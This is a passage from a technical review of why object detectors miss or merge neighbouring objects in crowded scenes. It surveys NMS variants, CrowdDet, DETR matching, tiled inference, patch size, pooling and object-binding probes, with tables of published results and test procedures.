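where fᵢ is the predicted density, scaled to run from 0 to 1 within the image. At the densest point the threshold is 0.8, so a correct box deletes a neighbour's only if the two are within 11% of a box width. For one detector, this raised AP on CrowdHuman from 88.3 to 89.5 and lowered the miss rate from 44.5 to 44.1. Because the scaling is separate for each image, the densest point of a nearly empty street also gets a threshold of 0.8. A tester should therefore check for duplicates around isolated people.

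A network can also learn to remove duplicates. Chu and colleagues tried two such methods, GossipNet and RelationNet, and each raised recall for heavily overlapped people from 64.9% to about 72.5%. But AP fell from 85.8 to 80.4 with GossipNet and 81.6 with RelationNet, because both methods let through many false positives. Chu and colleagues had not fully tuned either method, so the comparison may be unfair to both.

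Weighted boxes fusion averages overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. If it groups the correct boxes of two neighbouring objects, it produces a single box between them. *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* (Becker, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method merges distinct neighbours in dense scenes. A higher overall score with fusion therefore doesn't rule out more merged detections.

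### Auditing a claim about pedestrians in lidar data

We can test a published claim with the formula and some arithmetic, without a new experiment. Upganlawar (2026), in *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling*, describes a workshop competition entry in which the detector had to find vehicles, pedestrians and trucks in roadside lidar data after training only on simulated scenes. Upganlawar reports that an NMS threshold of 0.3 was deleting detections of pedestrians who stood in groups, and that raising the threshold to 0.7 only for pedestrians increased mAP from 0.0751 to 0.4295.

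This can't be right as stated. The mAP averages the AP of three classes, so a gain of 0.3544 means their combined AP rose by 1.06, and no single class can gain more than 1. The highest pedestrian AP in the report is 0.1893, which contributes only 0.063 to mAP, so vehicles and trucks must account for most of the gain, although their threshold supposedly stayed at 0.3.

The report's check on the new threshold has the same problem. Setting the NMS threshold to 1.0, which disables NMS, reduced mAP to 0.0376. If this had affected only pedestrians, the scores for vehicles and trucks would have kept mAP at 0.37 or more.

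Two other results in the report also conflict with the claim:

- An earlier version of the entry had already reached an mAP of 0.1898, well above the 0.0751 that serves as the starting point.
- On the last day, Upganlawar lowered the pedestrian threshold from 0.7 back to 0.3. This removed 2,039 of 11,522 pedestrian boxes but cost only 0.0032 in pedestrian AP, or about 0.001 in mAP. The entry had changed in other ways by then, so this was not an exact reversal of the first experiment.

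The geometry also makes a large effect unlikely. Two boxes 0.7 metres wide, one shifted sideways from the other, have an IoU above 0.3 only if their centres are within 0.7 × 0.7/1.3 = 0.38 metres. Two people walking shoulder to shoulder are usually further apart than that, although Upganlawar writes that the boxes of pedestrians less than a metre apart overlap above the threshold. The old threshold may still have deleted some pedestrians, because inaccurate boxes can overlap more than the people do, and Upganlawar mentions large position errors for pedestrians.

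Something else probably changed between the two measurements. For example, the original NMS may have let boxes of one class delete boxes of another, but the report does not mention this. A tester could check by running the same model on the same frames, changing only the pedestrian threshold and listing the AP of all three classes. Upganlawar used this kind of control for later changes, keeping the boxes of the other classes identical and checking that their scores did not change.

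### When two objects compete for one slot

Even perfect duplicate removal can't recover a person if the network never produced a separate box for them. One reason this happens is that training gives each prediction slot a single target, either one object or "background". Detectors with anchors usually assign each anchor to the object it overlaps most, if the overlap is large enough. Others assign each object the grid points near its centre.

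Suppose two people's boxes are both 40 pixels wide and overlap, with one offset 10 pixels to the right of the other. An anchor of the same size midway between them has an IoU of 0.78 with both. If the anchor were one pixel further left, its target would be the person on the left, and if it were one pixel further right, its target would be the person on the right. The image features at those two positions are almost the same, yet the network has to learn to give different answers. Chu and colleagues consider this a basic weakness of predicting one object per proposal.

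One remedy is to choose the targets more carefully. In the method of Zhao and colleagues, every object has one unit of "density" to distribute among the anchors, and an algorithm finds the cheapest distribution for the whole image. For object i and anchor j, the main part of the cost is:

cost(i, j) = (1 − φᵢⱼ) × [−log φᵢⱼ − Σₖ (1 − ψᵢₖ) log(1 − φₖⱼ)]

Here φᵢⱼ is the IoU between object i and the box the network currently predicts at anchor j, ψᵢₖ is the IoU between objects i and k, and the sum covers all objects other than i. The cost is low when the predicted box fits its own object and high when it also overlaps a neighbour.

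Suppose two people's boxes are 40 pixels wide and 24 pixels apart. A predicted box shifted 10 pixels towards or away from the neighbour has an IoU of 0.6 with its own person. But the cost is 0.40 if the box is shifted towards the neighbour and 0.23 if it is shifted away, so training tends to select the anchor whose box is further from the neighbour.

The anchors that receive the first 70% of an object's density become its positive examples. If an anchor qualifies for several objects, it goes to the one with the most density there. In tests with FCOS, a one-stage detector that uses grid points instead of preset boxes, this cost function gave an AP of 88.3 on CrowdHuman, compared with 86.2 for one based only on fit.

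### Letting one proposal predict two objects

Chu and colleagues remove the limit of one object per proposal. In their detector, CrowdDet, each proposal outputs two boxes with separate scores. During training, a proposal's targets are all objects that have an IoU of at least 0.5 with it. If there is only one such object, the target for the other output is "background".

The training software calculates the error for both possible pairings of the two outputs with the two people and uses the smaller one, so neither output is tied to a particular person. Two nearby proposals around the same two people can therefore have the same two targets, and the network no longer has to tell the proposals apart.

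Ordinary NMS could still delete one of the two boxes, so CrowdDet uses Set NMS, which never removes a box for overlapping another from the same proposal. An optional step rechecks the outputs to reduce false positives.

The table compares these remedies on CrowdHuman. The two-stage baseline is the same in both papers:

| Detector | AP | Jaccard index | Log-average miss rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
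| FCOS | 86.8 | 75.7 | 54.0 |
| with density-guided assignment | 88.3 | 78.6 | 44.5 |
| with density-guided assignment and NMS | 89.5 | 80.7 | 44.1 |
| Two-stage baseline | 85.8 | 79.8 | 42.9 |
| with density-guided assignment | 89.5 | 80.4 | 41.7 |
| with density-guided assignment and NMS | 90.4 | 81.7 | 41.9 |
| with two outputs per proposal, ordinary NMS | 87.4 | 80.8 | 42.8 |
| with two outputs per proposal, Set NMS | 90.3 | 82.0 | 42.2 |
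| full CrowdDet, with the further check | 90.7 | 82.3 | 41.4 |

Giving each proposal two outputs raised AP by only 1.6 points with ordinary NMS, and switching to Set NMS added another 2.9. The limit of one object per slot and duplicate removal can therefore affect the same pair of people, and fixing one may help little until the other is fixed too. A tester who tries the fixes one at a time could wrongly reject both.

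CrowdDet raised recall on CrowdHuman from 64.9% to 74.6% for heavily overlapped people and from 85.0% to 86.1% for the others. On CityPersons, it found 96 of the 108 heavily overlapped people, up from 64. The improved miss rates suggest that the additional boxes did not include many confident false positives.

The detector still missed about a quarter of the heavily overlapped people in CrowdHuman. One proposal can output at most two people, so when three overlap heavily, the third has to come from another proposal, and Set NMS may delete that box. Chu and colleagues found that two outputs per proposal were enough for almost all images, but testers working with dense crowds should count groups of three separately.

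### One-to-one matching in crowds

DETR and its successors seem well suited to crowds, because training pairs each person with a separate query and the models need no NMS. The first results were disappointing. Lin and colleagues trained DETR on CrowdHuman with 400 queries for 300 passes through the data, and it reached an AP of only 66.1, compared with 85.0 for Faster R-CNN after 20 passes. Deformable DETR, a variant in which each query draws on a small set of image positions, did much better:

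| Detector | AP | Log-average miss rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| DETR, 400 queries | 66.1 | 80.6 |
| Deformable DETR, 400 queries | 86.7 | 54.0 |
| Deformable DETR, 1,000 queries | 88.3 | 49.4 |
| The same, with exchange only between nearby queries | 89.0 | 47.3 |
| All repairs that use only full-body boxes | 89.5 | 45.6 |

Lin and colleagues traced part of the problem to the queries' starting positions. After training, these positions are spread evenly over the image, while people gather in a few places. Too few queries start near a dense group, so others have to move there from further away, and the network has little information about which query should detect which person. In their examples, some people had no query while others had more than three, so a detector can miss people even when it has far more queries than there are people in the image.

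Using 1,000 queries helped, as did letting each query exchange information only with the 100 queries whose boxes were closest. In the later layers, the full version also limits each query's attention to the area of its current box, so that it takes in less of the neighbours. The full version's recall was 94.0%, compared with 92.5% for the unmodified Deformable DETR and 90.2% for Faster R-CNN. The unmodified Deformable DETR therefore found more people than Faster R-CNN, but its worse miss rate suggests that it also produced more high-scoring false positives.

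Duplicates remain a problem because the queries have no order. *MDS-DETR* explains that two identical queries always produce identical outputs, so ordinary self-attention can't keep one and remove the other. It trains the first five decoder layers to produce several good boxes per object and the last layer to remove the duplicates. The last layer sorts the queries by score and lets each one attend to other queries only if they score higher. If no higher-scoring query covers the same object, a query can instead attend to one of ten extra learned vectors, which signal that it should be kept.

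On COCO, the fifth layer's output had an mAP of 11.4 without NMS and 49.7 with it. The last layer reached 49.8 without NMS, and adding NMS lowered this to 49.6. The last layer had therefore learned to remove duplicates without NMS. It is unknown whether it also keeps detections of objects that are close together, because the paper has no results on a crowd dataset, and COCO averages only 0.015 heavily overlapping pairs per image and class. The learned suppression also tends to grow stronger as boxes overlap more, so it could remove correct detections of neighbouring objects.

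*Order Matters* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested its method on CrowdHuman. The method sorts the queries so that likely duplicates follow the highest-scoring query for the same object. A recurrent network then processes the queries in that order and adjusts them. The method raised the AP of two detectors by 1.1 and 0.8 points. *CrowdQuery* (2025) describes another approach, which reduces the number of queries by applying NMS after every decoder layer.

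The paper also tests for leftover duplicates by adding NMS to a detector that normally has none. A rise in AP means that duplicates remained. For Deformable DETR with one decoder layer, NMS raised AP on COCO from 40.6 to 43.0. With the new ordering, AP was 46.3 without NMS and 46.6 with it.

On CrowdHuman, with the usual six layers, NMS at a threshold of 0.7 lowered AP from 46.5 to 46.2, while a threshold of 0.8 raised it to 46.7. There could still be many duplicates despite such small changes, because NMS may be removing both duplicates and correct detections of neighbouring objects, with opposite effects on AP. A tester should therefore count the two separately.

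### Merging detections across image tiles

Shrinking a large aerial image to the network's input size can make small objects disappear, so many systems cut the image into overlapping tiles, run the detector on each tile and combine the results. *GRAIN* (2026) notes that this produces duplicates in the overlaps and fragments of objects at the tile edges, which can displace real objects from a list of limited length.

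Ordinary NMS often fails to remove the fragments. In an example from Becker and colleagues, a fragment has an IoU of 0.41 with the complete box from the next tile, so NMS keeps both at a threshold of 0.5. Dividing the shared area by the area of the smaller box solves this, because a fragment that lies entirely inside the complete box then scores 1.

But this rule also deletes more correct boxes around neighbouring objects. For two equal boxes, the new measure is (w − d)/w, so a threshold of 0.5 deletes a correct box when the centres are within half a box width of each other, instead of a third. If a child's box lies entirely inside an adult's, the measure is 1 and the rule treats the child's box as a fragment of the adult's.

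Becker and colleagues developed an alternative, SCAHI, which combines the detector's raw predictions before deciding on boxes. It adds up the scores from all tiles in a grid of positions and object sizes, giving less weight to predictions near a tile edge. Each local peak becomes one detection. The grid's cell size is the object's size (the square root of its box's area) divided by a factor f.

If the cells are too large, two neighbouring objects form a single peak. A person whose box is 40 by 100 pixels has a size of 63 pixels, so the cells are about 13 pixels wide when f is 5. Two peaks need at least one lower cell between them, so the centres of two such people must be roughly 25 pixels apart. When f is 13, about 10 pixels are enough.

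The first version used a grid factor of 5. On VisDrone, a set of drone photographs, it lost 20 to 25 percentage points of recall on objects with an overlapping neighbour of the same class, even when SCAHI processed only one pass over the whole image. Finer grids, with factors between 7 and 13, recovered most of this loss. Adding tiles at the highest tested resolution improved AP by 1.1 to 1.5 points. For most detectors, almost all of this gain came from objects smaller than 16 pixels. A change that recovers small objects can also merge larger neighbours in the same images.

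The merging may not show up in overall scores at all. On DOTA, a set of satellite and aerial images, automatic tuning of FCOS kept the coarse grid because it gave a good mAP. With that grid, SCAHI and ordinary box merging had almost the same mAP and found nearly equal shares of the isolated objects, but SCAHI's share of the crowded objects was about 30 percentage points lower.

Tiles are not always necessary. On VisDrone, every detector that Becker and colleagues could train at a higher resolution scored 2.8 to 3.5 AP points higher in a single pass than with tiles and ordinary box merging. On DOTA, where the images were too large for this approach, tiles with SCAHI scored at least 4.3 points higher than the best single pass.

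A tester can check a tiled system for merges by shifting all tile borders by half a tile and running the same images again. If two objects have separate boxes with one set of borders but share a box with the other, the tiling affects the result. The tester can then compare the boxes from each tile before and after the combining step to see whether the detector merged the objects within a tile or the software merged them afterwards.

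## Measuring what is lost when objects share a patch or a pooled summary

A prediction slot can detect a person separately only if the network's internal vectors still distinguish that person from a neighbour. That distinction can disappear before the network predicts any boxes, either because one patch contains parts of both people or because pooling replaces their two vectors with one.

### What the maximum and the average discard

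Suppose a network represents each object by two numbers, the first high for cats and the second high for dogs. A cat gives (4, 1) and a dog gives (1, 4). Pooling combines the vectors number by number:

| Objects | Maximum | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cat | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Two cats | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | (8, 2) |
| Two cats, one dog | (4, 4) | (3, 2) | (9, 6) |
| One cat, two dogs | (4, 4) | (2, 3) | (6, 9) |

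Taking the maximum or the average gives the same vector for one cat as for two identical cats, so no later step can count the cats from that vector alone. The average preserves proportions, which the maximum loses, but only the sum gives a different result for each of the four rows. Hauke and Wałęga (2026) proved the same ranking for networks that pool vectors from connected points, in *How Aggregation Functions Affect the Uniform Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*.

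Attention behaves like an average because its weights normally add up to 1. In *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering*, Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2018) compare a picture of one cat with a picture of two copies of it side by side. The single cat gets a weight of 1 and the two copies get 0.5 each, so both pictures produce the same vector. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) attributes a transformer's failure to count grid cells of one colour to the same normalisation. A plain sum would keep the count, but ten cats would make the vector ten times as large, and Zhang and colleagues point out that networks are very sensitive to changes of scale.

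An average over a whole feature map loses less information, because the number of positions is fixed. If a cat with features (4, 1) fills one of 100 cells and the others are zero, the average is (0.04, 0.01), and a second such cat doubles the average. But one large cat that fills two cells gives the same average as two small cats that fill one cell each.

Position information can preserve the count if the network uses it before pooling. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) shows that when patches are identical, only their position codes can guide the exchange of information between them. Pooling afterwards can still remove the distinction between the objects. If the two cats' vectors also contain their horizontal positions, 0.2 and 0.8, their average is the same as the vector for a single cat at 0.5.

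Zhang and colleagues therefore count from the attention weights and the boxes instead of the pooled vector. Their method treats overlapping boxes as likely duplicates, so, like NMS, it has difficulty with objects that are close together. If its adjustable functions are left linear, it counts two correct boxes with an IoU of 0.6 as 1.38 objects, although training can change this figure.

### When two objects fall in one patch

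Suppose the patches have side P, and the centres of two objects are dₓ apart horizontally and d_y apart vertically. If the objects are equally likely to fall anywhere relative to the grid, the probability that one patch contains both centres is

(1 − dₓ/P) × (1 − d_y/P)

as long as both distances are smaller than P. Otherwise it is zero.

At 22 and 84 metres, where people in the CityPersons images are about 190 and 50 pixels high, two people side by side with their centres 0.5 metres apart are 56 and 15 pixels apart in the image. The table gives the probability that their centres share a patch:

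| Distance from the camera | 16-pixel patches | 64-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| 22 m | 0% | 13% |
| 84 m | 8% | 77% |
| 22 m, image shrunk to half size | 0% | 56% |
| 84 m, image shrunk to half size | 54% | 89% |

A shared centre patch matters most for small objects. The person at 22 metres covers dozens of 16-pixel patches, and many of these don't include any of the neighbour.

For touching nuclei, the patches along the border matter more than those at the centres. If a vertical gap of g pixels separates two objects, the probability that a patch P pixels wide across the gap contains pixels of both is (P − g − 1)/P. With no gap, the probability is 94% for 16-pixel patches and 98% for 64-pixel ones. With a 3-pixel gap, it falls to 75% and 94%, respectively.

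Many lidar detectors divide the ground into square cells seen from above. If each cell of the network's feature map covers 0.8 by 0.8 metres, two people 0.5 metres apart along one axis of the grid have a 38% chance of sharing a cell. With 0.2-metre cells, they never share one. Distant pairs share cells more often in a camera image, but not in this grid, because each cell covers the same area of ground at any distance. Distant pairs are still harder to detect because they reflect fewer laser points.

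### How neighbours mix across patches

Even when two objects lie in separate patches, their features can mix as receptive fields grow. If each convolution combines a cell with the eight around it, a vector on a grid of 16-pixel cells draws on an area 48 pixels wide after one layer and 80 pixels wide after two. An 80-pixel width is enough to span two people whose 40-pixel-wide boxes touch side by side.

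*Beyond Resolution* (2026) tested whether a transformer's pooled patch tokens could find another picture of the same object. The top result was correct in 79.3% of cases using only the patches inside the object's box, and in 58.3% using only background patches. Leaving out the background patches next to the object raised the background result to 62.0%, so light or colour from the object's edge can't explain it. A tester who reads a class from one patch's token therefore can't assume that the evidence came from that patch of the image.

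Objects can share a token without their count being lost. *ResVision* (2026) placed rows of identical simple patterns in images for a model that combines a vision transformer with a language model. Several patterns shared each 32-pixel token, yet a linear classifier read their number from the tokens with 100% accuracy, even when the language model reported the wrong number. Such rows are an easier case than people in a street.

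A patch border can also do harm by cutting an object in two. In *ResVision*, a pattern straddling a border lost 57% of the contrast between its features and those of its neighbours. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count* (2026) notes that the number of occupied patches equals the number of objects only if each object lies in its own patch.

To test whether the grid affects a particular detector, the tester can extend the scene shifts of the spacing sweep, moving the scene one pixel at a time across the width of the coarsest patch or feature cell while keeping the distance between the objects fixed. If the detector loses and regains the target in a pattern that repeats with the patch width, the grid is probably responsible. If the target stays lost at every shift, the cause is more likely wider mixing or a later step.

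### What a finer grid costs

Halving the side length of the patches quadruples their number. Attention across the whole image compares every patch with every other, so the computation for attention grows 16-fold. Doubling the input resolution also quadruples the number of patches, but it is useful only if the original image contains the extra detail.

Islam tested a compromise called VGTok, which uses small patches only where the image seems to need them, in *Variable-Granularity Tokenization for High-Resolution Object Detection* (2026). The table compares VGTok with higher resolution and with tiling on the VisDrone drone photographs. The YOLOv10s figures come from Becker and colleagues, and the Co-DETR figures come from Islam. Computation is in GFLOPs, billions of arithmetic operations per image. The two groups used different graphics cards, so times can be compared only for the same detector.

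| Detector and input | AP | GFLOPs | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10s, 2,048 pixels wide | 38.5 | 128 | 9.6 |
| YOLOv10s, 2,560 pixels wide | 39.5 | 203 | 13.6 |
| YOLOv10s, 2,048 pixels plus tiles, ordinary merging | 38.9 | 562 | 50.8 |
| YOLOv10s, 2,048 pixels plus tiles, SCAHI with fine grid | 40.7 | 562 | 77.3 |
| Co-DETR, 1,536 pixels wide | 45.5 | 7,005 | 113.6 |
| Co-DETR, 2,048 pixels wide | 48.4 | 12,956 | 179.8 |
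| Co-DETR, 2,048 pixels, VGTok with 70% of tokens | 47.9 | 9,822 | 152.5 |

YOLOv10s scored better with higher resolution than with tiles and ordinary merging, and used about a third of the computation. Higher resolution was also a better use of computation than a larger network. At 2,048 pixels, YOLOv10s scored 1.7 points above the larger YOLOv10m at 1,280 pixels, with slightly fewer operations.

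Low resolution only partly explains why detectors miss small objects. When Becker and colleagues halved the resolution of large objects, one detector's recall fell only from 82.5% to 80.0%. Its recall was 71.0% for objects that were small in the original photograph and had been enlarged to the same apparent size. They suggest that small objects are hard to detect partly because other objects often hide or crowd them.

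### Objects lost in coarse patches

VGTok starts with patches 64 pixels wide. It splits a patch into four if any part of it stands out enough from its surroundings, then applies the same rule to the 32-pixel patches. But it doesn't split the 20% of qualifying patches that have the least two-dimensional structure. A painted road line has strong contrast but varies in only one direction, so it usually gets a large patch, while a car has edges in several directions and usually gets small ones.

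Islam inserted this step into a trained detector without retraining it and compared the results with those of the same detector using only 16-pixel patches. An object counts as lost if the original finds it at an IoU of 0.5 and the VGTok version doesn't. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Patch at the object's centre | Lost, 70% of tokens | Rate | Lost, 60% of tokens | Rate |
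|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 181 of 38,392 | 0.47% | 264 of 37,860 | 0.70% |
| 32 pixels | 22 of 299 | 7.36% | 88 of 717 | 12.27% |
| 64 pixels | 21 of 68 | 30.88% | 57 of 182 | 31.32% |
| 32 or 64 pixels, left whole by the exception | 42 of 314 | 13.38% | 107 of 630 | 16.98% |
| 32 or 64 pixels, low contrast | 1 of 53 | 2% | 38 of 269 | 14% |

The rate rises steeply with patch size, but this doesn't isolate the effect of patch size, because VGTok sets patch size by content. An object in a coarse patch has low contrast or little two-dimensional structure, and either could make it harder to find. With 70% of the tokens, nearly all the losses in coarse patches came from those with little two-dimensional structure but not low contrast, so low contrast can't be the main explanation there. The rate for low-contrast patches may also be an underestimate, because an object that the original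 detector misses can't count as lost.

The 64-pixel figure is based on 68 objects. If these were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 21% to 43%. Coarse patches account for only a fifth of the 224 losses at this setting. Total recall fell from 96.77% to 96.50%, or by about 105 objects, so the VGTok version must have detected about 120 objects that the original missed. Many of the losses in 16-pixel patches may therefore be small, random changes in borderline detections.

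Unfamiliar input is another possible cause. VGTok shrinks each 64-pixel patch to 16 pixels before the network processes it, so a car 12 pixels wide becomes 3 pixels wide, and the network never trained on such patches. With 40% of the tokens, AP fell from 48.4 to 40.6 without retraining, but only to 44.6 with it. The retrained version also used a module that adds fine detail back to the coarse patches, so we can't tell from the recovery how much of the loss came from unfamiliar input.

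We can learn little about merged neighbours from these results. Two cars side by side have edges in several directions, so VGTok would usually split their patch. An object lost in a coarse patch is more likely to have shared it with background than with another object, although Islam does not break the results down by what shared the patch.

### A control for patch size and neighbours

A tester can separate these explanations by choosing the patch sizes directly instead of letting contrast decide. The test needs a detector that accepts mixed patch sizes, preferably retrained with sizes assigned at random so that coarse patches are familiar. It also needs pairs of objects small enough to fit together in one 64-pixel patch:

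1. Run the detector with 16-pixel patches everywhere, and keep the targets it finds.
2. Use 64-pixel patches around the target and its neighbour, and leave the rest of the image unchanged.
3. Shift the scene so that both objects lie in one coarse patch, then so that a patch border runs between them. The distance between the objects stays the same.
4. Repeat both positions with the neighbour removed.
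5. As a further control, coarsen an equally large area of empty background nearby instead.

Suppose the detector finds 200 targets with fine patches. These invented numbers show how many it still finds with coarse ones:

| Position | Target alone | With neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Room for both in one coarse patch | 160 | 115 |
| Patch border between them | 156 | 144 |

The coarse patch alone causes 40 more misses, because the first target now shares the patch with background. Adding a neighbour causes another 45 misses if it lies in the same patch but only 12 if it lies in the next one. The difference of 33 is the effect of sharing a patch with a neighbour. The same targets appear in every condition, so their contrast and shape can't explain this difference.

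### When patches show the class but the output is wrong

Pooling can also fail even when the local evidence is good. An image classifier based on a vision transformer has to reduce all its patch tokens to one vector. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) describes the two standard ways to do this: averaging the patch tokens, or adding a learned summary token that gathers information from them through attention.

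The logit lens can show which class an internal vector favours. It applies the network's final classifier to a vector that the classifier would not normally receive. If h is the vector and W the classifier's weight matrix, the class scores are

scores = W h

and the class with the highest score is the reading. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies this to the summary token after each layer, to see when the correct class first comes out on top.

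Readings from patch tokens are less direct. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) uses only the summary token, because training connects only the last-layer summary token to the classes. A patch may therefore contain information about an object in a form that the classifier can't use.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) used the logit lens on 75,000 composite images, each with one cut-out object pasted onto a background from another photograph. Their main network, ViT-B/16, divides an image into 196 patches. They call a wrong final answer "found-but-lost" if the logit lens gives the object's class for at least 20 patches, and "no detection" if it does so for fewer.

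Found-but-lost errors occurred in 14.1% of all images and accounted for about a third of the network's mistakes. In these errors, about 54 patches on average gave the correct class, compared with about 142 in the clearest correct answers and 3.5 in the no-detection errors. The true class was among the summary token's top five in 98.7% of found-but-lost errors, usually in second place, compared with 37% of no-detection errors.

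In the found-but-lost cases, the class read from the summary token was close to the true class until the last layer, where the similarity score between the two fell from about 48% to 23%. Part of this drop follows from how the cases are defined, since they include only images whose final answer is wrong. The patch vectors also contain information from the rest of the image, not only from their own patch.

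The same kind of error appears without a summary token:

| Network | Final vector | Accuracy | Found-but-lost | True class in top five of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | summary token | 57.2% | 14.1% | 98.7% |
| ViT-S/16 | summary token | 46.3% | 5.7% | 94.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | summary token | 58.7% | 8.2% | 96.2% |
| DeiT-B/16 | summary token | 52.5% | 8.3% | 96.9% |
| ViT-RelPos-B/16 | average | 51.9% | 14.9% | 95.1% |

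This can happen in the network that averages if, for example, the object scores 2 points higher than a background class in 54 patches and 1 point lower in the other 142. The average difference is (54 × 2 − 142 × 1)/196 = −0.17, so the background class wins even though the object scores clearly higher in more than a quarter of the patches.

Bersch and colleagues also tested whether the lost answers could be recovered. Their rule swaps the first and second answers when their scores are close, the two classes are dissimilar, and the patches for the second answer cluster more tightly. It corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and 428 others but made 456 correct answers wrong, which raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. They chose the thresholds on the same images, so this figure is probably too high. With the same thresholds, the other four networks gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points. The experiment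 shows that useful evidence remained in the patches, but it does not explain why the final vector did not reflect it.

The 14.1% comes from a classification test with one target object per image, so it doesn't carry over to detectors, and neither do the results of the crowding experiments on classifiers. Detectors come closest to this setup when a two-stage detector pools the features inside each proposal, or when a query gathers features from several positions.

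To test whether pooling a person's features with a neighbour's caused a miss, a tester can start with missed people who had a well-placed box that the classifier scored as background. For each one, the tester pools the features again without the cells that lie mainly on the neighbour, then reruns the classifier. As a control, the tester instead leaves out the same number of background cells. If the person's score rises from, say, 0.2 to 0.7 without the neighbour's cells but hardly changes in the control, the evidence for the person was present and pooling it with the neighbour's features hid it. If neither change raises the score, the features may have mixed before pooling, or the network may never have recognised the person.

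## Probing whether the network keeps features with the right object

The features of two neighbouring objects can survive every pooling step and still end up with the wrong object. Suppose a layer has one number each for red, blue, square and circle, and adds up the vectors of all the objects in view:

red square + blue circle = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

red circle + blue square = (1, 0, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

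Both scenes give the same sum, so no later step can recover which colour belonged to which shape. This is called the binding problem. A layer could avoid it by using a separate number for every combination, but eight colours and eight shapes would then require 64 numbers instead of 16. The layer could also store each object's vector separately, for example in different patch tokens.

The features that matter for detecting two pedestrians include the edges of their bodies. Suppose one person's box runs from 100 to 140 pixels across the image and a neighbour's from 130 to 170. If a vector encodes all four edges but not which ones belong together, the detector may combine the first person's left edge with the neighbour's right edge, producing a merged box from 100 to 170 pixels around both people. A binding error can therefore cause a merged box, although the box alone doesn't prove that one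 occurred.

### How superposition differs

The four directions in the colour example don't overlap, so superposition plays no part in the confusion. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of its effect. A layer stores two features in a single number by adding 1 for feature A and subtracting 1 for feature B. A positive value means A, a negative value means B, and zero means neither. This code fails only when both features are present, because they cancel out. If each feature occurs independently in 10% of inputs, the code fails for 1% of them.

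Superposition can therefore hide a feature, or make an absent one appear present, even when the image contains only one object. In a binding error, the network detects the right features but assigns them to the wrong objects.

Superposition may contribute to errors in crowded scenes, because it works when features rarely occur together, and two people close together may activate more features at once. But the direct evidence concerns deliberate attacks on classifiers. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model whose vulnerability to small, carefully chosen changes to its input more than tripled as superposition formed. In another experiment, the most damaging changes closely followed the overlaps between feature directions. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the directions stopped overlapping and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

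For larger image classifiers, the evidence is a correlation between attacks and overlaps. These experiments don't involve neighbouring objects. Superposition may still cause missed or merged objects, but none of the studies cited here measures it in a detector and relates it to those errors.

### Reading which patches belong together

To tell two pedestrians apart, a network needs some record of which patches belong to which person. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* tests whether patch tokens contain this record. The main network is DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. The researchers left it unchanged, ran it on ADE20K, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, and trained a probe to predict whether two patches lay on the same object.

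The probe takes two patch tokens, x and y, and calculates

P(same object) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

The matrices W₁ and W₂ reduce each token to a few numbers, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. The probe multiplies the two tokens because you can't tell from their sum whether they match. Suppose the patches of one car contain the value +1 and those of another car −1. The product is +1 for two patches of the same car and −1 for patches of different cars. The sum is +2 or −2 for patches of the same car and 0 for patches of different cars, so no single cut-off on the sum separates the two cases.

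The probe's accuracy reached 90.2%. Most pairs come from different objects, so always predicting "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The probe therefore removes about 64% of the errors that this trivial rule makes. The table compares networks by their best layer, with depth running from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end:

| Network | Training | Best accuracy | Depth of best layer |
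|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | unlabelled images | 86.7% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | unlabelled images | 87.5% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | unlabelled images | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | unlabelled images | 88.8% | 0.77 |
| ViT-L | image class labels | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | images with captions | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | reconstructing hidden patches | 76.3% | 0.13 |

MAE is only 3.7 points above the trivial rule, so a tester can't assume every vision transformer has a strong signal of this kind. Fine-tuning a backbone for detection may strengthen or weaken the signal, so the probe should use the deployed version.

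A probe that first assigned each patch to a class and then compared the classes did worse than the pairwise probe, so the tokens of DINOv2-Large contain more than the class of each object. But this extra information may not last to the end of the network. In a constructed test image with three red cars and a red boat, the probe separated the individual cars in the middle layers and increasingly grouped them together in later ones. One image can't show how common this effect is, but if it also happens with pedestrians, a detector that reads only the last layer has less information to tell them apart.

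### Distance and same-class neighbours

An average over all pairs also hides where the probe fails. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, used a similar probe but trained it on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. For two patches of the same object, the probability of "same" fell with the distance d between them:

P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

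The constant c is the level at which the curve flattens, and λ is the distance over which the part above c shrinks to 37% of its size. For DINOv3-Large on COCO, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart. The fit gave a λ of about 5.5 patches and a c of about 0.43. On ADE20K, the probability also fell with distance for three types of probe, though by varying amounts.

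A nearby pedestrian can exceed this range. A person 190 pixels high spans about 12 patches, each 16 pixels high. If the COCO curve applied to that person, only about 11% of the distance-dependent part would remain between head and feet. Weak links between distant parts of the same person are more likely to contribute to split detections than to merged ones.

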